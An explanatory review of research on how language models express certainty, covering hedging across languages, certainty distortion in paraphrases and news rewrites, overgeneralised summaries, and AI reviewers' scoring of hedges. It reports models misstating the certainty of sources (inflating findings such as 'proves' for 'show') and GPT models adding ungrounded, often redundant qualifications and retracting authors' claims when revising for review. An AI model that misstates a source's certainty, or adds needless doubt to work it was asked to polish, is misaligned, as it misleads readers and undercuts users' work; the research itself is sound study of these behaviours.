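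Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, kept the evidence fixed instead. They gave nine models lists of 100 probabilities, as if from a forecasting program, and asked which of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", best described the event's likelihood. The same range of forecasts appeared in six settings: cancer, severe drug reactions, floods, gambling, restaurants and the northern lights.

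The setting affected how well most models' descriptions followed the numbers, but no setting was consistently better or worse, and high stakes had no consistent effect. The setting had little effect on GPT-5.4, the strongest model, which used one phrase for each level of likelihood. Most of the others were small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so this sensitivity may matter less in the assistants people use most.

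These results don't rule out more cautious wording in medicine for the other models. The calibration score measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher probabilities. If a model chose a phrase one step weaker for every cancer forecast, the score would hardly change because the order of the phrases would stay the same. Comparing the phrases chosen for the same forecast in each setting would show whether this happens, and the researchers already have the data. They could also add a legal setting, such as the probability that a court will uphold a contract.

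### Language as a natural experiment

Languages differ in how much their speakers hedge, so translating a question changes the hedging conventions but not the facts. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites earlier research in which Japanese speakers tended to use hedges and German and Mandarin speakers used more boosters. English and French speakers mostly used moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure".

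Rathi and colleagues put 7,494 MMLU questions to GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models in all five languages. Each prompt included ten example answers, half with certain expressions and half with uncertain ones, all suggested by speakers of the language. Native or advanced speakers then rated the models' expressions as weak, moderate or strong. For the Llama models, a classifier trained on those ratings did this job. The table shows the figures reported for GPT-4o, along with results from a separate study of readers:

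| Language | Accuracy | Weak markers | Strong markers | Strongly marked answers that were wrong | Readers relying on strong markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.0% | 4% | 42% | 11.3% | 66% |
| French | 76.3% | 9% | – | 16.0% | 55% |
| German | 77.8% | – | 53% | 15.4% | 62% |
| Japanese | 77.1% | 59% | – | 14.9% | 79% |
| Mandarin | 75.8% | – | 80% | 18% | – |

German and Japanese make the best comparison. GPT-4o's accuracy in the two languages differed by less than a percentage point, yet the model boosted most of its answers in German and hedged most of them in Japanese. Accuracy can't explain that difference, and its direction matches the habits of human speakers. The Llama models are less useful because their accuracy varied so much between languages. Llama 3.1 70B got 34% of the questions right in German and 46% in Japanese.

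This is probably the strongest evidence so far that models follow human conventions of certainty when accuracy is nearly constant, but it has weaknesses. The example answers in the prompts may have shaped the wording of the responses, since the Japanese examples could have been more tentative than the German ones even though each prompt had five of each type. Different people rated each language, so the figures partly reflect how speakers of each language interpret its expressions of certainty. Agreement among the Mandarin raters was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.26). The researchers also collected the Mandarin answers about five months after the others, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

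The study didn't measure internal confidence, which could differ between languages even when accuracy is the same. It also can't show whether the models learned these habits in pretraining or post-training, since all three had already been through both.

Terranova and colleagues provide some support from 23 open models. Language was still associated with calibration after they controlled for accuracy, and the models were better calibrated in English than in every other language tested except French, where the difference was not significant. This result combines several measures of confidence, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from hedging.

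### How readers in each language respond

More hedging in Japanese protects readers only if they rely less on hedged answers. To test this, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced so few hedges in it. Participants saw difficult geography questions with the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Each person did this in both languages, so differences between people can't explain differences between the languages.

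In German and French, readers responded to weak and moderate markers much as they did in English. In Japanese, readers relied more on answers with any marker, including a hedge, than in English. Readers have less reason to treat a hedge as a warning if hedges are routine in the language.

This does not necessarily conflict with the finding by Terranova and colleagues that Japanese speakers took high-certainty phrases to express less confidence than others did. People can find a phrase less confident and still decide to act on it, especially if the alternative is looking up an obscure fact.

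Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk by multiplying the share of strongly marked answers that were wrong by the share of such answers that readers relied on. For GPT-4o, this gives 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese, and they conclude that the extra hedging in Japanese does not reduce the risk.

However, these figures give the risk per boosted answer, and GPT-4o boosts fewer answers in Japanese than in German. Multiplying by the share of boosted answers gives a risk per question of about 3% in English, 5% in German and at most 5% in Japanese, where GPT-4o hedged 59% of its answers and so could have boosted no more than 41%. A full estimate would also include wrong answers that readers accept despite a hedge. These would probably add most to the Japanese figure, because GPT-4o hedged most of its Japanese answers and readers were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than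 in English.

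## How to test whether a model preserves certainty when it rewrites science

A framing test can mislead if the new frame changes the model's accuracy or internal confidence along with its wording. A rewriting test mostly avoids this problem because the source text sets how certain the output should sound. If a radiologist writes that a shadow "could represent an early pneumonia", a faithful paraphrase expresses the same degree of doubt. The model doesn't have to diagnose the patient, and the researcher doesn't have to grade any answers.

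The test measures whether a paraphrase keeps the source's level of certainty, not whether that certainty is justified. If the source overclaims, a faithful paraphrase overclaims too, and a model that tones the claim down fails the test even if its version is more accurate.

### Measuring certainty distortion

Belem and colleagues use the term certainty distortion for a change in expressed certainty during a rewrite that was meant to preserve meaning. If c is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1, the shift is:

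δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

The distortion rate is the share of rewrites with a nonzero δ. The researchers never calculate c itself, because their language-model judge only identifies which of the two texts sounds more certain.

They also count rises and falls in certainty separately. If 4 of 10 rewrites sound surer than their sources, 2 sound less sure and 4 sound the same, the distortion rate is 60% and the ratio of rises to falls is 2. Three rises and three falls would also give 60%, but the average certainty might not have changed.

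The sources were 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Five models paraphrased each finding and also rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist would. They paraphrased each radiology sentence and also simplified it. These are the distortion rates, in per cent:

| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
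|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of these shifts are slight. Counting only the judge's "clearly" answers lowers the rates for news to between 4.3% and 15.6%. The lowest rate in the table, 12.5%, is no higher than the false-alarm rate of the judge's earlier version.

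But some changes are serious. One paper said the culture of a medical specialty "appears to be" a significant factor in antibiotic decisions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the decision "is heavily influenced" by it. Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

Belem and colleagues suggest that models distort findings more than radiology sentences because they have seen similar general claims in pretraining and fall back on familiar phrasing. But their results can't show that the subject itself makes the difference, because the prompts and the kinds of sentences also differed. The prompt for paraphrasing findings told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which pushes them to replace words like "may" or "suggests". The prompt for paraphrasing radiology sentences had no such instruction, and the one for simplifying them asked the models to preserve all clinical information.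 Many of the radiology sentences were also plain descriptions, such as "The right lung is clear", which are hard to make more certain.

### Which models inflate certainty

Most of the five models raised certainty at least 1.5 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered it roughly equally often on the findings. In radiology, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

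Some of the imbalance could arise because a hedged sentence has more room to become more certain than less certain. To check this, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the findings with the most certain quarter. Four of the models raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the least certain quarter, but lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most certain quarter.

Shortening explains only part of the increase in certainty. A model that cuts words may first remove phrases like "the evidence suggests", and shorter rewrites did sound more certain. But several models still raised certainty in roughly half of the news rewrites whose length was within one word of the source. Distortion also became more common when the models always chose the most probable next token, so randomness in word choice isn't the cause.

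The results for larger models from three of the companies are more mixed. This table covers news rewriting, with the falls calculated by subtracting the rises from the total distortion rate:

| Model | Sounds surer | Sounds less sure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% |
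| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Larger Claude models inflated certainty less often, while the two Gemini models inflated it at nearly the same rate. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, so the claim that language models inflate certainty is too general. The judge was GPT-5.4 mini, which could have affected the results for its own model family. But when scored by an older trained model, GPT-5.4 mini also lowered certainty more often than it raised it (16.4% vs. 10.8%).

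Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. The researchers had each model paraphrase a text and then its own output until it had produced five versions. For the scientific findings, most of the distortion appeared in the first version. For the radiology sentences, increases in certainty kept accumulating, but decreases did not. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In one chain, tiny pleural effusions went from "could be" there to "may be present" and then "are present". Each change is small enough that someone comparing it only with the previous version might accept it.

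Models also tend to raise certainty when they rewrite longer texts. When the five models paraphrased or summarised 500 abstracts from 2020, 15% to 25% of the claims that appeared in both versions changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The method used to match claims between versions has not yet been validated against human judgements.

Together, instructions to preserve the meaning, not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty reduced average distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases in certainty close to balance, so they nearly canceled out on average. But someone who reads a single rewrite still has about a 40% chance of getting the wrong certainty.

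### Are the models imitating journalists?

Every model distorted the same findings more when it wrote them as news, by between 5 and 27 percentage points. Because the source didn't change, this is good evidence that the requested genre affects expressed certainty. The wording also supports this. When a finding began "These studies provide evidence that", three of the five models began their versions with "Researchers have discovered" or "Scientists have discovered". Human journalists also tend to drop hedges from scientific findings.

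The models distorted certainty more often than journalists did, which suggests that they weren't simply reproducing what journalists do. When Belem and colleagues applied their judge to the news sentences that people had written about these findings, the distortion rate was 23.9%, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models. The researchers treat this only as a rough check, because the journalists had more context and different aims.

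The human figure is probably also too low. The researchers kept only findings whose news version had scored at least 4 out of 5 for how well its information matched the source, which would tend to exclude cases where a journalist had changed the claim's strength. The models' rewrites went through no such filter. A fair comparison would give journalists and models the same findings and the same instructions.

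Even if the gap remained, it would rule out only accurate imitation, because a model told to imagine that it is a *New York Times* journalist might exaggerate the genre, as a person doing an impression would. But imitation of news can't explain the distortion in ordinary paraphrases.

The models' own beliefs don't seem to explain the shifts either. The researchers asked each model whether it supported or opposed each finding and how sure it was, then compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was only about −0.1, which is evidence against the idea that certainty in rewrites reflects the model's confidence, although the test used stated beliefs and did not measure internal confidence. Post-training remains a possible cause, but the study included no base models that could help test this.

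### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can keep every hedge and still claim more than the source. "The drug may help children" is hedged, but it is too broad if the trial included only teenagers who were already taking another drug. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantifier ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

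The sources included 100 abstracts from medical journals. This table shows the share of texts with a generalised conclusion when the prompt simply asked for a summary, and when it also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Writer | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
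| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee write that Llama 3.3 70B was 39 times more likely to generalise than the original texts, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of texts with a generalised conclusion rose at most 4.7-fold, from 20% to between 76% and 93% depending on the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 generalised in nearly the same share of their summaries, 40% and 41%. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that only ChatGPT-4.5 differed significantly from the original texts, because the two results fell on either side of the threshold for significance (p = 0.064 for Claude and p = 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5).

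Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but have not tested, that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They used only one accuracy prompt, so the result is a reason to test such prompts before relying on them but doesn't show that they usually backfire.

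They also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion did not differ significantly between the experts' summaries and the articles, but were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. As with news, the models departed further from the source than human writers did. But the experts were writing for other experts, and the prompts did not tell the models to write for experts.

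In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may inherit the habit of overgeneralising from their training texts. The statement also suggests that people who rate answers during fine-tuning prefer widely applicable ones. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals such as *Nature*, 88 already had a generalised conclusion, compared with 20 of the medical ones. Models that generalise in medical summaries may therefore be following norms they learned from general science journals. An easy test would be to tell a model to write for a medical journal.

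Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. This is a fair criticism of the measure, since writing "coffee does not increase" instead of "coffee did not increase" is a normal way to report a result. Peters and Chin-Yee also accept that generalisations can make science easier to follow. But some changes would be wrong for any purpose. Llama 3.3 70B concluded that dulaglutide was "effective and safe" from a finding that two doses of the drug improved glycaemic control over 26 weeks. The original conclusion, as Peters and Chin-Yee quote it, includes no claim about safety.

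They collected their last summaries in March 2025, so the rates describe models that companies have since replaced.

### Models that add too much doubt

More recent GPT models can make the opposite mistake. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before the release of ChatGPT. They gave 12 models each paragraph without the rest of its paper and asked for a revision that would hold up under peer review.

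Another model then checked every sentence for ungrounded qualifications, meaning limits or doubts that the original paragraph does not support. These could be statements that the results do not show something, new doubts, or vague restrictions such as "in the evaluated settings". The researchers tested the checker by planting 308 such sentences, and it caught 97% of them. The checker also tracked whether each original claim was kept, softened or retracted.

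The table gives ungrounded qualifications per 100 words for two requests. The last two columns show what happened to the authors' claims in revisions for peer review.

| Writer | Polish | Revise for review | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
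| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.02 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6 Astra added about one ungrounded qualification per 100 words, and did so in almost every paragraph that analysed results. The human authors were also writing for peer review but added them at less than a twentieth of that rate, so the model can't have learned its rate by copying how computer scientists usually write papers. The rise across GPT versions suggests that something in OpenAI's training changed, but outsiders can't tell what. Reasoning effort doesn't explain the rise, because every version from GPT-5.1 onward ran at the same high setting.

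Searching for a list of words like "may" and "suggests" would miss much of this change, because GPT-6 Astra mostly added statements that the results do not show something, as in "does not by itself establish".

### Which requests trigger the qualifications

Liao and colleagues next tried nine versions of the request, with a rule against adding results, numbers or citations. These are the effects on the authors' claims in GPT-6 Astra's revisions:

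| Request | Softened | Retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for an internal report | 7% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for a top conference | 11% | 0.0% |
| Make it hold up under review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 33% | 9.5% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| Make it hold up under harsh review | 33% | 5.8% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
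| State claims as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |

The seven requests from the third row down all concern the same paragraph, for the same kind of conference. The genre was constant, but the share of softened claims ranged from 11% to 33%. The share depended on whether the request asked the model to check or defend the claims. Asking for accuracy had almost as much effect as mentioning review.

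The setup may encourage this behaviour, because a model that has to make a paragraph withstand criticism without seeing the rest of the paper or adding results can do little except weaken the claims. But other models had the same constraints, and Claude Opus 5.5 softened only 15% of claims when asked to make the paragraph withstand review. GPT-6 Astra also added qualifications when it wrote new paragraphs from a sheet listing a paper's method and results, even though the request didn't mention review.

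The models differed even more when each one wrote a critical review of the paragraph and then revised the paragraph in response. After one round, the three most recent GPT models had retracted 11% to 25% of the original claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Was the caution justified?

A qualification that lacks support in its paragraph can still be supported by the rest of the paper. Two PhD students therefore read the full papers and judged how GPT-6 Astra had handled 58 claims when asked to address a reviewer's concerns. They didn't know which model had written the revisions. The automatic tracker had marked 46 of the claims as retracted and 12 as kept or softened.

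The students agreed that 48 of the claims had changed. Both judged 28 of these changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. All 20 changes to claims that both found overstated or contradicted were warranted, and all 4 changes to claims that both found supported were unnecessary. They agreed on only 18 retractions, so the automatic tracker probably overstates how often GPT-6 Astra retracts claims. Both found 13 of those retractions warranted and 1 unnecessary.

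The retractions therefore mostly corrected the authors. For example, one paper attributed a result to input length without separating length from other differences between its datasets. Without seeing the rest of the paper, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the comparisons did not establish this explanation, and both students agreed. A model can often be right about this without checking any evidence, because authors tend to offer explanations they haven't tested.

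The added qualifications were less useful. The two students checked 60 of them, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. A redundant qualification gave a careful reader no new information, often because the original had already limited the claim.

This makes certainty distortion harder to interpret, because a judge that compares the rewrite only with its source would count a justified correction as an error. That standard is right when someone asks for a paraphrase, since they want to know what the authors claimed, but not when an author asks for help making a claim accurate.

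### How inflation and over-qualification can both occur

The two kinds of study gave the models different tasks. Turning one sentence into a news story leaves little room for limitations, and the genre favours firm statements. A model revising a paragraph for a reviewer has room to add doubts, and the request seems to call for them.

Model families also differ in how they change certainty. GPT-5.4, the only model tested in both studies, lowered certainty more often than it raised it when rewriting science as news, and it softened a fifth of the authors' claims when revising for review. Claude and Gemini models mostly raised certainty in news rewriting, and Claude Opus 5.5 added few qualifications when revising for review. OpenAI's models may therefore tend to lower certainty in both tasks, but nobody appears to have run the news test on GPT-5.5 or later versions.

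Polishing may not preserve certainty, even though it was found to add no ungrounded qualifications. Liao and colleagues used a tracker that labeled claims strengthened in revision, but they report rates only for weaker, retracted and missing claims. A polished paragraph could therefore have lost some of its hedges without affecting the published figures. The researchers could settle this by using the labels they already have to report how often each model strengthened claims under each request.

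A rewrite can also overstate certainty in one place and understate it in another. A model could change "may improve accuracy" to "improves accuracy" in one sentence and add in the next that the results "do not establish general superiority". A single score for the whole paragraph might then show no change, so researchers should compare certainty claim by claim and count added statements separately.

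### Do AI reviewers punish or reward hedges?

Two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about how language models respond to cautious writing when they review papers. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 produce a confident and a hedged version of 504 conference submissions without changing their scientific content. The confident versions had 0.8 hedges per 1,000 words and the hedged ones 13.6, compared with 1.5 in the originals. Six models then reviewed every version. These are their average scores out of 10:

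| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six AI reviewers scored the hedged versions significantly lower than the originals. The wording could also change acceptance decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the hedged version of 2.8%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers reward confident rhetoric, but only two of the six scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, and two scored them significantly lower. The results are much better evidence that AI reviewers penalize hedging than that they reward confidence.

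Liao and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. Two AI reviewers scored single paragraphs higher when the writing model had addressed a reviewer's concerns than when it had only polished the text. For GPT-6 Astra, the overall score rose by 1.22 points out of 10. The researchers then had another model delete only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 revised paragraphs. The overall score fell by an average of 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12.

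The most likely explanation is that the two studies added different kinds of hedging. Macharla Vasu and colleagues give examples from their own paper, in which "We therefore evaluate" became "We therefore attempt to assess". This makes the authors sound unsure of what they did, but it doesn't identify anything that could be wrong. The qualifications in the other study usually told the reviewer which conclusion the results do not support. A reviewer judging whether claims match the evidence has reason to reward that, but not "attempt to". The AI reviewers in that study still criticised GPT-6 Astra's revisions for being overly cautious about five times as often as its polished versions, though they gave the revisions higher scores.

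Other differences between the studies could also contribute, since one used whole papers and the other single paragraphs, and they used different reviewer models. Deleting the qualifications also shortened the paragraphs, and scores fell further in paragraphs that lost more words. But scores still fell by 0.41 points in the third of paragraphs that lost the fewest words.

In a follow-up test, Macharla Vasu and colleagues used a program to insert hedges into the confident versions, and three reviewer models lowered their scores. But the same three also lowered their scores when the program inserted boosters into the hedged versions, so some of the effect could come from awkward sentences. Awkward insertions can't explain the main result, for which a language model rewrote the text instead of inserting words by rule.

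The AI reviewers preferred the revised paragraphs and rated them as clearer, but four PhD students found them harder to read than the polished ones. Liao and colleagues gave the students GPT-6 Astra's polished and revised versions of 20 paragraphs, with each student seeing only one version of each paragraph. The revised versions scored 5.05 out of 7 for ease of reading, compared with 5.75 for the polished ones. The students also thought the authors sounded less certain in the revised versions (3.38 out of 5, compared with 4.35). Four readers are too few to represent readers in general, but developers who trained a writing model on such AI reviews could end up rewarding qualifications that people find tiresome.

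Researchers could test whether the type of addition explains the conflict by writing three versions of the same paragraph. The first would have extra hedge words, the second a specific limit that the paper supports, and the third an equally specific limit that gives the reader no new information. The additions would be the same length, and the same AI reviewers and human readers would score all three versions. If the AI reviewers penalised the hedge words but rewarded both limits equally, they would be responding to how specific a qualification sounds, not to whether it is needed.

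## How to check and improve the match between hedges and confidence

A hedge can suit its genre and please a reviewer but still poorly reflect the model's confidence. Checking the match means comparing the certainty expressed in each claim with the model's internal confidence in that claim.

### Scoring a hedge

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced a score that several later studies use:

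faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim, judging only from the answer. The researchers estimate confidence from the agreement among 20 repeated answers. Suppose a model writes "I think he was born in 1961", which sounds 60% certain, and 18 of the 20 answers agree. Confidence is 0.9, which is 0.3 above decisiveness, so the score is 0.7. A flat "1961" would have scored 0.9. Needless hedges therefore lower the score, as missing ones do, but whether the answer is right doesn't affect it.

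Estimating confidence from token probabilities takes less computation. If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36. Long answers would look doubtful on this measure, so researchers often use the geometric mean, which is 0.71 here. But the model splits probability between "1961" and "August 1961" even though the two answers are consistent, and companies often don't reveal token probabilities. Using repeated answers avoids both problems but takes much more computation.

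A model that is nearly always confident would get a good average score without ever hedging. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues sort answers into ten levels of confidence and give each level equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then scores 0.5, which they treat as the baseline.

This baseline is too easy to beat. A model that made every answer sound 50% certain would score 0.75, because its wording would on average be 0.25 away from its confidence, even though its hedges would carry no information. A score above 0.5 therefore needs support from a second measure, such as the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

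Models from 2023 and early 2024 did badly on both. Yona and colleagues put two sets of factual questions to five Gemini and GPT models. None hedged unless asked, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the models were told to hedge if uncertain, the best score rose to 0.70, but the correlation between hedging and confidence remained weak. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and didn't hedge others even though they answered differently each time.

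### Does "fairly certain" mean the same thing everywhere?

This score depends on how people read hedges. If a model uses "fairly certain" differently from people but always for the same level of confidence, a user could learn what the model means by it. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are this consistent in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, using seven models and seven datasets, including medical exam questions and legal cases. They recorded how often answers with each marker were right, then used that share to predict the accuracy of new answers with the same marker.

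The average error was 8.2 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and 17.7 points on other datasets. Asking the models for a percentage gave an error of 16.6 points, slightly less than relying on a marker's record from another dataset. The ranking of the markers also changed between datasets. The average rank correlation was only 0.21, so a phrase that went with more reliable answers in one dataset often didn't in another.

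Liu and Cohan asked the same question about internal confidence instead of accuracy. For each marker, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it. The table shows how far this average was from the model's confidence in new sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how well the ranking of markers agreed between datasets:

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Ranking agreement | Ranking agreement without unhedged answers |
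|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The rankings look stable mostly because the researchers counted "no hedge" as a marker. Four of these five models distinguish hedged from unhedged answers fairly reliably, but one hedge from another much less reliably.

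Stronger models don't clearly solve the problem. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but its confidence also varied less from marker to marker than almost any other model's. If a model uses all its markers with nearly the same confidence, that confidence is easy to predict, but the reader learns very little from the markers.

### Why a marker might fail on a new dataset

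Unstable markers are what genre imitation would predict, but there are simpler explanations.

The most likely one is difficulty. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the accuracy of a marker correlated with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset at an average of 0.76. This would happen even if a model's habits never changed. Suppose it writes "fairly certain" in 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, whatever the subject:

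| | Right answers | Wrong answers | "Fairly certain" and right | "Fairly certain" and wrong | Accuracy of "fairly certain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy dataset | 80 | 20 | 48 | 6 | 89% |
| Hard dataset | 40 | 60 | 24 | 18 | 57% |

The phrase is much less reliable on the hard questions because the model didn't become more cautious as the questions got harder, not because it switched to another field's conventions.

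The question format also affects how accurate a hedge is. A pure guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and a quarter of the time with four options, so the accuracy of even an honest "I'm only guessing" depends on the format. Liu and colleagues count it as a failure that few markers had an accuracy below 10%, but on most of their datasets a model would have to do worse than chance to score that low. Small samples are a less likely explanation because, although the main analysis included markers that appeared only ten times, the results were similar when the researchers required 100 appearances.

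A more basic gap is that all of these datasets consist of questions and answers. A medical exam question shares a domain with a medical article but not a genre, and it doesn't call for the hedging of a discussion section. *MetaFaith* found that neither the subject nor the format of the task had a distinct effect on faithfulness across ten datasets. This is some evidence against a strong effect of domain but leaves the effect of genre open. Testing that would require putting claims of equal difficulty into a news story and a discussion section, then checking whether the same hedge goes with the same internal confidence in both.

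One result suggests that some hedges are habitual. Liu and Cohan found that wording and internal confidence differed most for the markers that models used when they were most confident. When confidence is close to 1, wording that differs much from it must sound less sure. So the models seem to have hedged some answers that they would have repeated nearly every time.

### A direction inside the network

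If expressed certainty and internal confidence are separate, it should be possible to find them separately inside a model. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for expressed certainty in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each layer of a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for questions the model answered in uncertain language, and separately for questions it answered in confident language. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's internal space.

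Adding this direction while the model wrote made its answers sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound surer. A direction taken from one set of trivia questions also worked on two others. The researchers measured it at the last token of the question, so the model had information about how sure the answer would sound before it started writing.

Expressed and internal uncertainty were only moderately related. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on one dataset, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on the third. The last figure is probably too low because the model refused to answer 43% of the questions in that dataset. The measure of internal uncertainty is based on consistency, so it counts a repeated "I don't know" as certainty.

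Ji and colleagues then used the direction as a remedy. When they detected a likely error, they added more of the direction the further the wording fell short of the internal uncertainty. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and confident | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong but hedged | 0% | 3.4% |
| Right | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Refused | 19.1% | 27.9% |

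Confident errors fell by about 10 points, but only a third of that drop came from errors becoming hedged. The rest came from errors becoming refusals, and some answers that had been right became refusals too. The direction may therefore affect refusals as much as hedging words like "may". Part of the effect also came simply from disturbing the network. On one dataset, a random direction reduced confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the real direction. On the other two datasets, the real direction did much better than a random one.

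This is good evidence that researchers can change a model's expressed certainty directly. It is weaker evidence that they can do so without affecting its internal confidence, because questions that get uncertain answers also tend to be harder, and the direction could reflect both expressed uncertainty and difficulty. A stricter test would be to add the direction, ask each question 20 times, and check that the answers vary no more than before.

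The method could also test whether a model hedges because it is imitating a genre. If the direction were more active when the model continued a discussion section than when it continued a textbook passage about the same finding, the genre would be making the model sound less sure.

### Asking for better hedges

The easiest way to improve the match is to change the prompt. *MetaFaith* uses a prompt that describes the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. On a set of questions about obscure facts, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score was 0.57 with a plain request for hedges and 0.75 with the *MetaFaith* prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.53 to about 0.73. Accuracy stayed about the same, and human judges preferred the answers from the *MetaFaith* prompt to those from the plain request 83% of the time.

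A version of the prompt without the description of self-awareness achieved roughly half to three quarters of the gain in the four models tested, so much of the improvement came from better instructions about hedging. The best score also equals what a model would get by making every answer sound 50% certain, so the prompt may work partly by making models hedge more evenly. Consistent with this, Liu and Cohan gave four models a similar prompt and found that the levels of confidence behind different markers moved closer together in all four.

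It didn't make markers more stable across datasets either. The error on other datasets stayed the same in one of the four models and rose slightly in the other three.

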